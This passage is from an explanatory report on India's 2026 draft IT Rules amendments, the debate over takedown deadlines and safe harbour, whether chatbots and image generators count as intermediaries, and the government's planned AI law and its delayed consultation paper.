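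MediaNama's announcement gives the agenda but no speakers. The first session, "Victims of Censorship in India", was for people whose content had been taken down. The second was about Rule 3(4), takedown deadlines and safe harbour "in the context of Shreya Singhal". In that 2015 case, the Supreme Court held that an intermediary must remove content only when it has "actual knowledge" in the form of a court order or a government notice. The listed topics included a shift from that standard to continuous compliance, in which a platform must keep watch all the time. The third session was about news content and the committee of officials that reviews it.

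AI came up under the topics of short deadlines and "automated content removal without oversight", but had no session of its own. The two topics are connected because a platform with three hours to act on each order has good reason to automate removal. If the software is as unreliable as the deepfake detectors that MediaNama's participants discussed in 2024, it will remove lawful posts too.

The agenda started from the critics' view of the draft. Its session titles refer to victims, an "expanding mandate" and "expanded reach", and none suggests a session on the government's case for the amendments. Officials may have made that case in the open discussions.

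A week before the event, Pahwa discussed the draft with the cybersecurity researcher Srinivas Kodali and the journalist Sanjay Kapoor in a webinar hosted by the magazine Frontline. According to Frontline (2026), critics feared that platforms under pressure to comply would remove political and critical content before anyone ordered them to. The government responded that the changes would strengthen enforcement.

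On 24 April, the day after MediaNama's event, SFLC.in held a closed-door round table on the same subject with lawyers, journalists, campaigners and platform representatives. SFLC.in's *Event Note* (2026) records a more careful argument from some participants, who said the draft changed who has the power to enforce the law but not which speech is unlawful in India. Previously, takedown demands went through intermediaries, which could review them to some extent. This explains why the two sides could describe the draft so differently. The ministries could call it procedural because it created no new speech offence, but procedure is the only protection for someone whose lawful post is taken down.

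The Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies and human rights groups, rejected the ministries' description in its *GNI Statement on India’s Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines* (2026). It called the changes substantive and a threat to speech, privacy and due process.

### Who answers for what a chatbot writes

The labelling rules did not settle whether a service that generates content can have safe harbour at all, a question that had come up at MarketsNama in 2023. The IT Act defines an intermediary by what it does with a particular electronic record on someone else's behalf, such as receiving, storing or transmitting it. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence under India’s IT Rules* that this definition assumes the record already exists. Some AI services can meet the definition, probably including a tool that sharpens a customer's photograph.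 A chatbot fits it poorly because it writes a new record in reply to the user's question.

Section 79 is also difficult to apply to chatbots. A service that does more than give access to other people's information generally keeps its protection only if it does not select or modify what it transmits. A chatbot's developer can argue that the user chose the subject and that no employee selected the words. But the developer trained the system that selected them, and the user may not have known what it would produce.

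Commenting on the 2025 draft of the labelling rules, Dhruv Garg of the Indian Governance & Policy Project thought India had "implicitly chosen" to treat generative AI platforms as intermediaries, which gave them a plausible claim to safe harbour. The government was less definite, telling Parliament on 29 July 2026 that their status depends on the nature of each service and the functions it performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

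That answer makes legal sense but creates a problem for the labelling rules. Their main sanction is the loss of safe harbour, which does not affect a company that never had it. If a court decided that an image generator is not an intermediary, its owner might be fully liable for a harmful picture but have no duty under the IT Rules to label harmless ones. Labels are easiest to apply at the generator, because the company knows the picture is artificial. MeitY therefore has a practical reason to treat generators as intermediaries, even though they fit the definition poorly.

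The same company can also be only a host for some posts but not for others. An article on Mondaq distinguishes platforms that merely make AI available from those that build it into their own service, and cites Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, as a case where safe harbour is in doubt. When a user of X posts a picture made elsewhere, X is hosting another person's content. When Grok makes the picture at a user's request and posts it in reply, X has a much weaker claim to be only a host.

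Safe harbour is also little help in dividing responsibility among several companies. Suppose a bank buys a language model from a developer and uses it in a chatbot, which falsely tells a customer that a named businessman is a fraudster. The customer posts the answer on a social network. The developer controlled the training, the bank chose how to use the model and what instructions to give it, and the customer decided to publish the answer. The social network has the clearest claim to safe harbour, because it only hosted the post. Liability among the other three depends on the general law.

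Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (2026) argues that the general law handles AI badly because it does not adequately recognise the different participants in the chain, leaves unclear what counts as a "product" or a "defect" in an AI system, and makes causation hard to prove. The law firm's proposals include re-examining the role of control in Indian liability law and creating a safe harbour designed for AI liability. Control is a reasonable place to start, but in the bank's case three parties each had some of it, and a court would still need a way to weigh their shares. The graded system in the November 2025 guidelines was supposed to provide one.

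### The planned AI law

In June 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that "there is a requirement for a new law" because AI had changed the world so much since Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000. MediaNama's report *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law, reversing MeitY’s own position* (Azdhan, 2026) pointed out that he was also contradicting his own 2023 reply to Parliament.

The ministry's senior official, S. Krishnan, agreed on 3 July. He said the IT Rules and other existing provisions had dealt with the early concerns but it was probably time to look at separate legislation, though he would not give a date, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). The government was also examining whether AI companies should have the same legal protection as social networks, according to Outlook Business' *What is safe harbour and why is India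 rethinking it*.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) reported that the paper would be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, meaning one that combines legal duties with technical safeguards. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) lists AI safety, deepfakes and harm to users among the subjects to be covered. In Delhi on 23 October, Vaishnaw said that the risks of AI now justified a law and that the consultation would begin in the coming weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

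Safe harbour itself may not survive in its present form. On 6 November SFLC.in (2026) responded to an Indian Express report that MeitY had begun discussing whether to reconsider the protection for all intermediaries. The discussions also covered closer oversight of social media and advance notice to the government about products. Advance notice would be milder than the permission MeitY demanded and then dropped in March 2024, but it would again involve the government before a launch.

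Removing safe harbour would make the argument over chatbots matter much less, since no service would have the protection. Platforms would also lose their incentive to follow the labelling rules, so a new law would need its own penalties. And they would be liable for deepfakes they failed to detect, a liability Pahwa said in 2024 that no platform could survive.

The consultation paper was late. On 6 December, four weeks after the promised date, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to recent advances in AI, amid global concern about AI's implications for encryption.
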